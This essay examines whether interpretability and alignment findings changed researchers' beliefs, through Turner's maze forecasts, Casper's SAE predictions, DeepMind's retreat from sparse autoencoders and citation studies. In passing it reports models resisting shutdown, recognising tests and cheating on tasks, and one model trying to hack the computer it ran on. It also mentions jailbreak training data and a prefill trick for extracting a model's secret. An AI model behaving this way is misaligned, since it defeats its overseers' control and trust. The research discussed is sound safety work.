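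The strongest factor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right corner, with the mouse more likely to go for cheese near that corner. The fourth factor was the distance from the decision square to the corner. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was larger, which was the opposite of what the team expected, and they wrote that it confused them. One reader found it natural, since a mouse with a longer walk to the corner should be more easily drawn to the cheese.

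Another reader warned that regressions can mislead when their variables are correlated. Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, therefore checked the analysis the following month. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. With a correlation of r between two variables, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of roughly

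1 / (1 − r²)

which here is about 4.6. Statisticians often treat anything above 4 as a warning.

They concluded that the number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the top right did influence the mouse. The effect that had confused them was probably a statistical artefact, so the reader who found it natural had probably explained an effect that didn't exist. The straight-line distance to the cheese, which shard theory had predicted would matter, had only weak support. Leaving it out reduced the regression's accuracy by less than one percentage point in the first set of 10,000 runs and not at all in a second set. Turner said that, in hindsight, he would not have made it a headline result.

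The influence of the top right still fits shard theory, because the mouse had always found cheese there during training. But Grietzer and Turner described a rival explanation in which the mouse has a single fixed goal. It might gain value on every turn from being near the top right, gain a bonus for reaching the cheese, and prefer to get both sooner. They doubted that this explanation would predict the mouse's behaviour well in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

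A sceptic in the comments proposed a more decisive test, which was to train a stronger learning algorithm, DreamerV3, on the same task. The sceptic offered to bet at even odds that the mouse would then reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, as a single-minded cheese-seeker should. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by more than 99%. They did not settle on a bet, but they expected different results from the experiment. Much of Turner's questionnaire could not separate the two sides in this way. Most respondents who publicly answered the question about the mouse's goals gave 10% or less to a single goal, although one gave it 80%. Evidence against a single goal therefore confirmed what most of them already thought. The respondent who doubted that the team could steer the mouse, for example, gave 10% to a single goal, 40% to several and 50% to "something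 else weirder".

### Turner's three estimates

In his best-documented forecast, made soon after the cheese vector worked, Turner gave a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed on the maze network. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing unpublished results and related work he had since learned about.

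Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 against the claim would justify the fall from 60% to 35%, and a ratio of about 3.4 in its favour would justify the rise to 65%. The record shows that Turner made two substantial updates in opposite directions, with a reason for each, whereas the first and last estimates alone would suggest that he had hardly changed his mind. It is much more informative than the testimony in the previous section, although outsiders could not check the unpublished results.

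After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude in May 2024, Turner returned to the comments and wrote that he had been "extremely prescient" in giving 60% credence to the technique being a big deal for language models, well before anyone had tried steering vectors on them. He deserves some credit, because he had made the forecast public more than a year earlier and researchers did go on to use the technique widely.

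But the record is more modest than Turner's 2024 account suggests. He originally claimed that such edits could quickly change a model's values, but added that whether they would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely", and that he was ambivalent about stronger versions of the idea. In 2024 he did not mention that his confidence had at one point dropped to 35%. The 2023 post also cited earlier work by Subramani and colleagues, who had used steering vectors to change the style of sentences.

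A forecast of 60% is also not very bold. If it comes true, its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Turner's foresight would be impressive if other researchers would have given the correct outcome a 10% chance, a sixth of what he gave it, but much less so if they would have said 50%, since his forecast was only 1.2 times as high. We don't have their forecasts, so we can't tell which comparison is fair.

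Turner had promised a retrospective with the team's own answers to the questionnaire. In December 2025, LessWrong's list of posts linking to the questionnaire did not include one, though a shorter account may exist in a comment. When a reader asked in 2023 about missing results, Turner said that the team had not answered every question, and that he had included some so that readers couldn't guess what the team had found. That was a sensible way to keep the quiz fair, but it meant that some forecasts couldn't be scored.

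Turner had said that shard theory helped him reach the truth faster, and that judging its contribution carefully would depend on reviewing his recorded predictions. Because that retrospective is missing, outsiders have only the results he chose to mention: an expected effect that later looked weak, an unexpected one that turned out to be an artefact, and three estimates about vectors. On 1 April 2023, *[April Fools'] Definitive confirmation of shard theory* joked about the theory being "instantly experimentally confirmed", but seriously advised people to see how well they can predict today's alignment results before forecasting what much more capable AI will do.

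### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper made a cleaner set of forecasts on 5 May 2024. Casper expected Anthropic to publish a new paper on sparse autoencoders and listed ten things it might contain. The paper appeared on 21 May and described millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper marked the predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). Their full wording is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, under the title *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. In the table below, each item adds 1 − p to the score if it happened and subtracts p if it did not, where p is the probability Casper gave it.

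| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers change behaviour by editing hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard efficient methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
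| Running a model through its autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Researchers find and fix a new flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| The autoencoder detects abnormal inputs without special training | 15% | No | −0.15 |
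| Researchers make a model more robust by training it while disturbing its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the method | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The probabilities add up to 3.74, so Casper expected 3.74 of the ten things to happen on average. Three did, for a score of −0.74. These were the first three on the list, of which he had expected 2.74. None of the other seven happened, though he had expected one of them on average. Those seven mattered most to him, because he wanted evidence that autoencoders were useful in practice and could compete with other methods. He concluded that the paper was full of brilliant experiments but had underperformed his expectations. He was also beginning to worry that Anthropic's approach might be better explained as "safety washing" (presenting work as safety research to improve a company's image) than as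 practical safety work.

### How large was the surprise?

The number of successes would vary by chance even if all of Casper's probabilities were right. If the ten events are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of p(1 − p) over the events, where p is each event's probability. That sum is 1.04, so the standard deviation is about 1.02. The shortfall of 0.74 is less than three-quarters of a standard deviation, and Casper's probabilities imply a 43% chance of three or fewer successes.

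Everything to which Casper gave more than a 50% chance happened, and nothing else did. By his estimates, this was the most likely combination of outcomes, with a 25% chance. The score was still negative because seven small probabilities can add up to one expected success even when each event is unlikely.

Casper's score measures whether the paper did more or less than he expected, not whether his forecasts were accurate. Someone who gave every item a probability of zero would have scored +3, despite being wrong about three near-certainties. Casper forecast very well by the Brier score, where lower is better. He averaged 0.022, while his own probabilities implied an expected score of about 0.104. The paper did less than he expected on average, but it gave him little reason to think his view of the field was wrong.

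The seven failures could also give only limited support to his concern. By Bayes' rule, a result can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1 divided by the probability of the result. On Casper's numbers, the chance that none of the seven would happen was 33% if they were independent, so their absence could at most triple his credence in safety washing. A credence of 10% could have risen to 30%, but only if safety washing guaranteed that all seven would be missing. The limit would be lower if the seven tend to occur together, which seems likely because a team that compares its method with others on one task may well do so on several.

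So the score of −0.74 can't justify much concern, but Casper had better reasons to be concerned. He thought Anthropic described its results too broadly, for example by stating that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models. He also complained that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, such as Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT. His other complaints were that Anthropic didn't submit its work to peer review and that the company and its staff heavily promoted each new paper. None of the ten predictions covered these complaints, so a reader should judge them directly and give the score very little weight.

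### Replies to Casper

Casper had linked Anthropic's publicity to a policy memo that said recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem in AI. Cody Rushing replied that the investment firm a16z was responsible for the memo's error, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained unsolved. Nanda agreed, and said a16z was lying to governments and had not been misled by hype. Casper called these points basically fair, but thought that sweeping statements about interpretable features still contributed to public misunderstanding.

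Chris Leong thought the criticism was too strong because researchers needed to know whether the method worked on large models, and outsiders couldn't afford to run that experiment. He added that he would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the robustness of its approach within a year. His reply is useful because he set a deadline and specified what would count against his view. Greenblatt thought the work was useful but that others had consistently overrated this team's papers, and he found that pattern worrying in a field that aims to detect subtle dangers.

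Another commenter compared the paper to a company whose share price falls after it earns a smaller profit than investors expected. The comparison fits the score well, but a share price can fall simply because investors were too optimistic, so the fall doesn't show that the managers were pursuing a different goal.

Zack Davis asked whether the paper's steering examples weren't already a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had started from features that looked promising instead of choosing the edits first, and had not compared the results with other ways of changing a model. Both points are reasonable, but Casper was scoring his own forecasts, so the result depended heavily on his judgement. If he had counted these examples as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, he would have recorded four successes and a score of +0.26.

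Manifold's market covered a much more demanding claim, that researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten things within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so five of the remaining seven were needed. The market's probability was 16% at one point before it closed. It resolved NO on 2 June, after its creator presumed that the threshold had not been met and invited objections.

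The outcome fits Casper's low expectations, but it would have been the same whether researchers had achieved none or four of the remaining seven, and four would have been a great success for sparse autoencoders. The market also had only 18 traders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the practical question more directly by comparing autoencoders with good alternatives on ordinary tasks. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to serve more ambitious purposes. This work helped turn Nanda towards simple probes.

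### What forecasts leave out

How informative a forecast is depends on how it is scored. Two of Turner's questions asked what his team would "conclude", so a respondent who understood the network perfectly could still lose points by misjudging the team. The optimist answered both with "conclude what you want" instead of a number. Casper later wrote a second list of predictions for the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A member of DeepMind's team objected that the outcome would depend on how each group divided its results into papers, and recommended asking what would happen by a certain date.

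Even when a forecast clearly fails, it may be unclear which belief was wrong. One reader asked whether Turner's team had also written down what they would expect if particular assumptions were true and if they were false. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, people can blame a wrong forecast on whichever assumption they care about least. Suppose a forecaster expects to redirect the mouse because they believe that it has a cheese goal and that this goal is stored in a few activations. If editing those activations doesn't redirect the mouse, they can give up the second belief and keep the first. Had they written beforehand that success was 80% likely if the mouse had a cheese goal, they would also have to lower their confidence that it has one.

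The people who make forecasts are not a random sample of alignment researchers. Turner's respondents were volunteers interested enough in shard theory to fill in a long form, and at least one had heard about the results. Casper was already a critic of the field. People who have never thought about a question may have more to learn from a finding than people confident enough to publish a forecast. Surveys that ask a wider group what results they expect could reduce this bias.

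Forecasts also can't cover a question nobody has thought to ask, such as whether Othello-GPT uses the labels "mine" and "theirs". Turner's questionnaire included the option "something else weirder", but choosing it correctly would not have shown that someone knew what would be found. All ten of Casper's predictions were about which experiments Anthropic would report and how useful they would be. None was about the features themselves, such as the paper's finding that some respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. His score of −0.74 therefore doesn't measure how much he learned from the paper about how Claude represents concepts.

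## Did findings change what researchers work on?

Researchers can make forecasts and statements with little effort, but changing their research agenda usually means abandoning unfinished work and skills that took years to build. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then largely stopped trying to improve them. Few teams would abandon a year's work just to seem open-minded, so this decision is better evidence of a changed belief than an announcement would be, although it is harder to tell which belief changed.

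### Why a change of agenda is ambiguous

Suppose a team thinks autoencoders have a 20% chance of producing 50 units of benefit, while its best alternative has a 40% chance of producing 20. The expected benefit is 10 units for autoencoders and 8 for the alternative, so the team works on autoencoders. If a disappointing experiment halves their chance of success, their expected benefit falls to 5 units and the team switches. But the team would also switch if more capable AI models raised the benefit of the alternative from 20 units to 30, because its expected benefit would then be 12. Outsiders would see the same switch in both cases, even though in the second the team had learned nothing new about autoencoders.

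A team can also change its beliefs without changing what it works on. If its estimate for autoencoders fell from 20% to 17%, autoencoders would be worth 8.5 units and would still be the best option.

What alignment researchers work on also depends on how soon they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Many want their work to be ready before then. If a method needs ten years of development, and a team lowers its estimate of the chance of having that long from 50% to 20%, the method loses 60% of its expected value, however good it is.

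Funding and fashion also influence what researchers work on. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, complain that attention to the field depends too much on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of sparse autoencoders' popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. If some researchers took up autoencoders because Nanda did, some will have dropped them because he did, so we shouldn't count each researcher's decision as an independent judgement of the evidence.

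### Google DeepMind's bet on autoencoders

The DeepMind team took up sparse autoencoders after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), hoping they might make any activation interpretable. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. At the time, Nanda wanted to be able to look into a model and see whether it was being deceptive, according to t3n's *So will Google Deepmind KI-Systemen in den „Kopf“ schauen*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review article.

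For the first half of 2024, the team mainly tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately while using few features. It succeeded. Perfect reconstruction would have been a major achievement, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would let researchers do. In a talk in December 2025, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in those months.

The team then looked for a practical task on which autoencoders might beat simpler methods. It chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every activation, so it might learn accidental features of the training data. A sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features:

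score = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Here each f is the strength of a feature and each a is a weight that the probe learns. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the autoencoder had a feature for each concept. They predicted that a probe limited to those features would work better on unfamiliar requests, because it should be less able to learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

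### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues reported the results on 26 March 2025. They had trained probes on 4,046 requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, they added "jailbreaks", text meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

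The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, scoring above 0.999 on the scale used in the CHIVE study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

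Smith and colleagues had not trained their autoencoders on a chatbot's conversations, so they checked whether the autoencoders were simply unsuited to chat. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information that mattered most for unfamiliar requests.

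The autoencoders did help in one way. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless requests included questions, and cleaned the data. The linear probe benefited from the cleaning too, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to autoencoders. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well.

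### How strong was the evidence?

The team found the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". That seems right, because a good autoencoder might also have failed the test. One reader pointed out that the model may use a concept slightly different from the one in the researchers' labels. If the autoencoder found the model's concept, a probe built on it would make mistakes on the test even though the autoencoder had described the model correctly. The reader thought it would be more damning if autoencoders failed to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

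Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This doubt makes a loss weaker evidence against autoencoders. Suppose they had given the sparse probe a 30% chance of losing if autoencoders find a model's real concepts and an 80% chance if they don't. After a loss, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their credence that autoencoders find real concepts from 50% to 27%. If the 30% should have been 60%, the same loss should lower it only to 43%.

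Several weak results can together justify a larger change in belief. Kantamneni and Engels tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced categories, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, and autoencoders rarely had an advantage in any of these conditions. Other teams reported poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. If autoencoders lost four independent tests, and each loss was evidence as weak as in the second calculation, a credence of 50% would fall to 24%. The real results were probably not fully independent, since different teams' autoencoders are likely to share flaws.

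The team also argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, researchers should not have found it so hard to think of tasks on which they beat simple alternatives. The few clear successes mostly involved niche tasks or simple concepts. This is a good argument because many people had been looking for successes and wanted to find them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the parallel study, admits that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win". They were repeatedly fooled by promising results, until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared.

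The DeepMind team therefore stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders, at least for now. It kept them as a tool for exploring strange behaviour and said it might return to them if someone fixed their main problems. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### From one method to the whole programme

On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now wanted its work to directly help AGI go well. It would check its progress with "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems in current models, such as finding a planted goal, that resemble problems expected in future ones. The team would try simple methods first, whether or not they involved looking inside the model.

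Its reasons were a mixture of findings and circumstances:

| Reason | Kind | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probes did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar requests | Finding | Usefulness of autoencoders |
| Autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and larger ones keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed | Finding | Usefulness of autoencoders and how models work |
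| Networks compensate when researchers disable a part | Finding | How models work |
| Reading a model's written reasoning explained why it resisted shutdown | Finding, but not from inside the model | Usefulness of simple methods |
| Newer models recognise tests, cheat on tasks and show other behaviour relevant to safety | Circumstance | Which problems researchers can study |
| Researchers can train models to have a known hidden goal | Circumstance | Which problems researchers can study |
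| AGI might be only two to five years away | Circumstance | Which work will be ready in time |
| Few interpretability researchers take a pragmatic approach | Circumstance | Where an extra researcher helps most |

Changed circumstances alone could explain much of the shift toward practical projects. In his talk, Nanda stressed that researchers could not have studied models' awareness of being tested a year earlier, because models had not shown enough of it. Better models made practical projects more attractive, just as they raised the value of the alternative in the example above.

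Shorter timelines seem less important if we accept the team's account. It said it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research without feedback tends to go astray. The team also denied trying to prove its usefulness to Google, and pointed out that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. People can therefore reach this view without Google's incentives, but those incentives may still have influenced the team.

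Colleagues also influenced the team, which thanked Rohin Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were" and credited several outside sceptics. The effect of their arguments is hard to separate from that of the team's own experiments. The team had known some of the arguments for years and acted on them only after its experiments went badly, which suggests that the experiments mattered. But Shah may have needed several years to persuade the team.

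### Did the findings cause the change?

To help judge whether a finding caused researchers to change their agenda, an outsider can check whether the finding came before the change, whether the researchers named it as a reason at the time, whether the change matches what they found, and whether other people with the same evidence also changed course.

The team reported its decision to stop prioritising autoencoders together with the experiments that led to it, so the timing suggests that the findings changed its work. But it is not entirely clear which came first. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists an advertisement for researchers in applied interpretability before the post with the negative results. The team was therefore already moving towards practical work when it published those results, though it may have known them when it placed the advertisement.

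The timing of the broader turn is less clear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple steering vector exposed misbehaviour. That audit can't have started the change, because it took place in autumn 2025, after Nanda's team had begun to change direction. A footnote in the post acknowledges this, describing the audit as an unusually clear demonstration and attributing the change to lessons from many projects. Nanda's doubts about complete explanations go back at least to 2023.

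In March 2025, the team named its evidence and said how much weight it gave that evidence. That account deserves more trust than the December account, which used the failed prediction as its main example in a story about how to do research. The team described the prediction only after it had failed, so there is no dated forecast like Turner's. But hindsight bias would have made the team more likely to say it had expected the result, so its admission of surprise is fairly credible.

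The team's decision about autoencoders also matched the evidence closely. Autoencoders had done badly at detecting a concept that researchers already had in mind, but they had helped reveal a problem nobody was looking for. The team stopped trying to improve them, recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute, and kept autoencoders for exploration. It announced Gemma Scope 2 later in December 2025, which suggests it still saw some value in such tools.

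The experiments do not fully justify the team's broader shift away from seeking a complete understanding of networks. A failed test of autoencoders is only weak evidence against other ways to reverse-engineer a network. It does support a more general lesson, that a team can spend months improving its scores on its own metrics without learning whether its method works. The team called the importance of proxy tasks one of its biggest updates, but researchers can accept that proxy tasks matter and still aim for complete understanding.

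### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had much of the same evidence and kept working on related methods. A month after DeepMind's decision, Amodei called for more work on interpretability and hoped to have his brain scan for AI within five to ten years. The two groups disagreed less than their decisions suggest. The DeepMind team agreed that autoencoders and similar tools were good for discovering unexpected things, and its examples included Anthropic's finding that Claude plans its rhymes. Anthropic had also seen slightly better results when it used autoencoders to detect misuse of biology. Its probes combined the strongest activation of each feature anywhere in a request. The same approach helped little in DeepMind's test, and Smith and colleagues suspected that in their case the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the request.

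In the comments on the DeepMind results, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks gave another reason for a smaller reaction. Many people had hoped that autoencoders would lead to a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and Marks agreed that they should now change their minds a lot. But Marks had always treated autoencoders as a sophisticated way to group similar activations, and someone with that expectation could sensibly carry on after the same results. To show that this was not hindsight, Marks quoted statements from before the results, including one from April 2024 that even poor understanding of a model might be enough for useful safety work.

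Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that researchers had made real progress towards complete explanations. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple language-model behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models with few connections instead of explaining ordinary ones. Gao hoped the work might lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

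DeepMind's experiments don't refute this, because Gao's team didn't rely on autoencoders to interpret a finished model. Gao also weighed the risk of failure differently, accepting that full understanding might be impossible but thinking the potential benefit large enough to justify trying. A commenter who considered the goal unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, and thought that they and Gao might not disagree much about what to do. People with quite different beliefs about interpretability can therefore support nearly the same research.

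### Critics who felt vindicated

Hendrycks and Hiscott cited DeepMind's decision as evidence that mechanistic interpretability had failed. They thought that AI models, like the weather, are too complex to explain from their smallest parts, and that researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead. They overstated the decision when they wrote that DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The only work the team had stopped prioritising in March 2025 was basic research on autoencoders.

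When the broader pivot came, Hendrycks commented that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". The pivot confirmed an existing belief, since Hendrycks had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems. The results are some evidence for that early scepticism, and the success of the linear probe also fits Hendrycks's preference for patterns across many neurons. But Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", whereas the DeepMind team, whose pivot followed a change in belief, still saw partial progress.

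Some people reached the pragmatic view before these experiments. One commenter on the December post had announced a move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier, because the ambitious version did not seem to be working. This suggests that general disappointment was enough to persuade some researchers, and that the failed probes were only part of the reason the field changed direction.

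Other critics thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. Ngo repeated his argument that researchers can hardly ever foresee the uses of a major breakthrough, this time citing Newton and Darwin. The team had anticipated this kind of objection in its post. It agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many in interpretability already did. It added that its members disagreed about the right balance.

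A different commenter questioned whether results on current models would hold for future ones. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. This worked well enough to impress the DeepMind team, but the commenter expected smarter models to recognize the technique and resist it. If so, simple methods might outperform interpretability tools on today's models but not on later ones, and a team that followed current results would abandon the tools too early.

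### Renewed interest in 2026

Interest moved to new tools in 2026. In May, Anthropic released natural-language autoencoders, one of the tools in the CHIVE study. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second, trained together with the first, tries to rebuild the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). As with a sparse autoencoder, researchers can test an explanation by how much of the activation it preserves, but a person can also read it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this readability as the motivation, since the output of earlier tools was too complex to understand without further interpretation.

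Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also led the study in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. Kantamneni then worked on a different method with a similar aim, but had by then moved from MIT to Anthropic, so the new agenda may partly reflect a new employer. It is also not yet clear that the new method avoids the problem with sparse autoencoders, because it didn't improve predictions on the CHIVE test.

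Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can try interpretability tools, lists further releases, including a "Jacobian lens" in July and an "ICA lens" in November. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten in September, the field was "starting to feel exciting again", though researchers had abandoned the hope of a single technique that would explain everything. That suggests disappointment with sparse autoencoders did not lead to a general loss of interest in looking inside models.

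Researchers also still use sparse autoencoders. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to investigate why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those concepts had helped restrain it. The DeepMind team had continued to recommend this kind of exploratory use.

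The biggest argument of the year was about single neurons. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and later joined the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. He too changed direction, but back towards the field, since he had once left interpretability pessimistic about its future, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

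Readers reacted very differently to the essay. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited people at OpenAI did not work on interpretability, while specialists such as Gao thought the essay was fine. Mowshowitz considers it an important update but warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

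Nanda called Cammarata's result "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, and that a neuron whose main role is known could still play a dangerous role in combination with others. This fits his reasons for the pivot. He had given up on complete explanations because so much would remain unexplained, and finding a main meaning for 70% of neurons does not solve that problem.

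### Which belief moved?

The DeepMind team's decision about autoencoders is strong evidence that the team changed its mind about the method. It had invested heavily in them, a prediction failed, and it changed its work accordingly. The broader pivot is good evidence that the team became less hopeful about complete reverse-engineering, but stronger models and other circumstances make it harder to say how much of that change came from findings.

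The team's view of how models work may also have changed. The team now thinks networks contain some clear structure that explains the main causes of their behaviour, along with many messier rules that affect performance. But it says the pivot did not depend on this view, so we can't tell from the pivot how firmly the team holds it.

The pivot is much weaker evidence about alignment. When the team asked itself whether it was just giving up, it answered "maybe" about complete reverse-engineering, but said it felt "great" about its actual goal of making AGI go well. It had concluded that researchers could do useful safety work with partial understanding. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports this conclusion for one problem in one current model, but does not show that partial understanding will be enough for more capable systems.

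People with opposite views of how hard alignment is could also choose the pragmatic agenda. Someone who expects modest improvements to make AI safe would want researchers to work on them. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard and thinks little time is left might want the same work, because nothing more ambitious would be ready in time.

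## What can citations reveal?

Few findings lead anyone to drop a research programme, but well-known ones collect citations, which are easy to count. The number of later works that cite a paper shows how often authors thought the reference belonged in their text, but not whether they would have written anything different without it. A citation counts the same whether the paper overturned the citing author's view or was mentioned only for decoration.

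In a 1980 study, the information scientist Linda Smith tried to trace the influence of Vannevar Bush's famous 1945 essay "As We May Think" on the design of information retrieval systems. But many of the documents that cited the essay mentioned it only in passing.

### What authors say about their own references

For *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) emailed people who had published a paper in 2015 and asked how much each of two references in that paper had influenced their research choices. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2, where 2 meant the reference had led to something like an extra sentence in the discussion.

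Citations of highly cited works were more likely to reflect a major influence, rated 4 or 5. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. A high citation count is therefore some evidence of influence, but at 15.6%, about 840 of a paper's 1,000 citations would come from authors who did not consider its influence major.

Authors found 58% of their references before the project or early in it. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, when it was usually too late for a reference to affect their research question.

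The survey is a limited guide to alignment research. Only about 15% of the people contacted finished it, and computer science was not among the 15 fields it focused on. Its questions were also about research choices rather than beliefs, and a researcher can change one without changing the other.

Citation counts can also affect opinions. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited each work. Seeing the counts lowered their ratings of works in the less cited half and made no substantial difference to the rest.

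### How a weak claim gained authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in muscle fibres and injures them in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this claim and classified their 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical.

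Four papers from one laboratory reported data supporting the claim, while six papers reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the neglected papers had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Two of the other three came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so other researchers apparently ignored them because of their results, not because of who wrote them.

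Some authors cited unfavourable data as if it were favourable. One study had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients, but three later papers reported that it confirmed the claim. Others stated a hypothesis as fact and cited a paper that had only suggested it. Review articles with no new data then spread the claim further. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21, even though nobody had refuted the critical data.

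Someone who looked only at the citation counts would have thought that evidence was gradually persuading a field. This is one claim in one specialty, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. But the same could easily happen to an interpretability finding. "Claude 3.5 Haiku planned some of its rhymes" is a careful summary of what Anthropic's researchers found, and a few papers later it could become "language models plan ahead".

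Independent checks would help prevent this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside stress test of its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. The measure is also rather harsh, because a paper that reports a new result can seldom cite a replication of it.

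### Sorting citations by purpose

Researchers have tried to improve on citation counts by recording what each citation is for. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) had two trained annotators sort 1,969 citations from papers on language processing into seven functions. About 52% gave background, 19% used the cited work's data or methods, and 17% made a comparison. Only 5% cited a work as motivation, even though the team had searched for extra examples of that kind.

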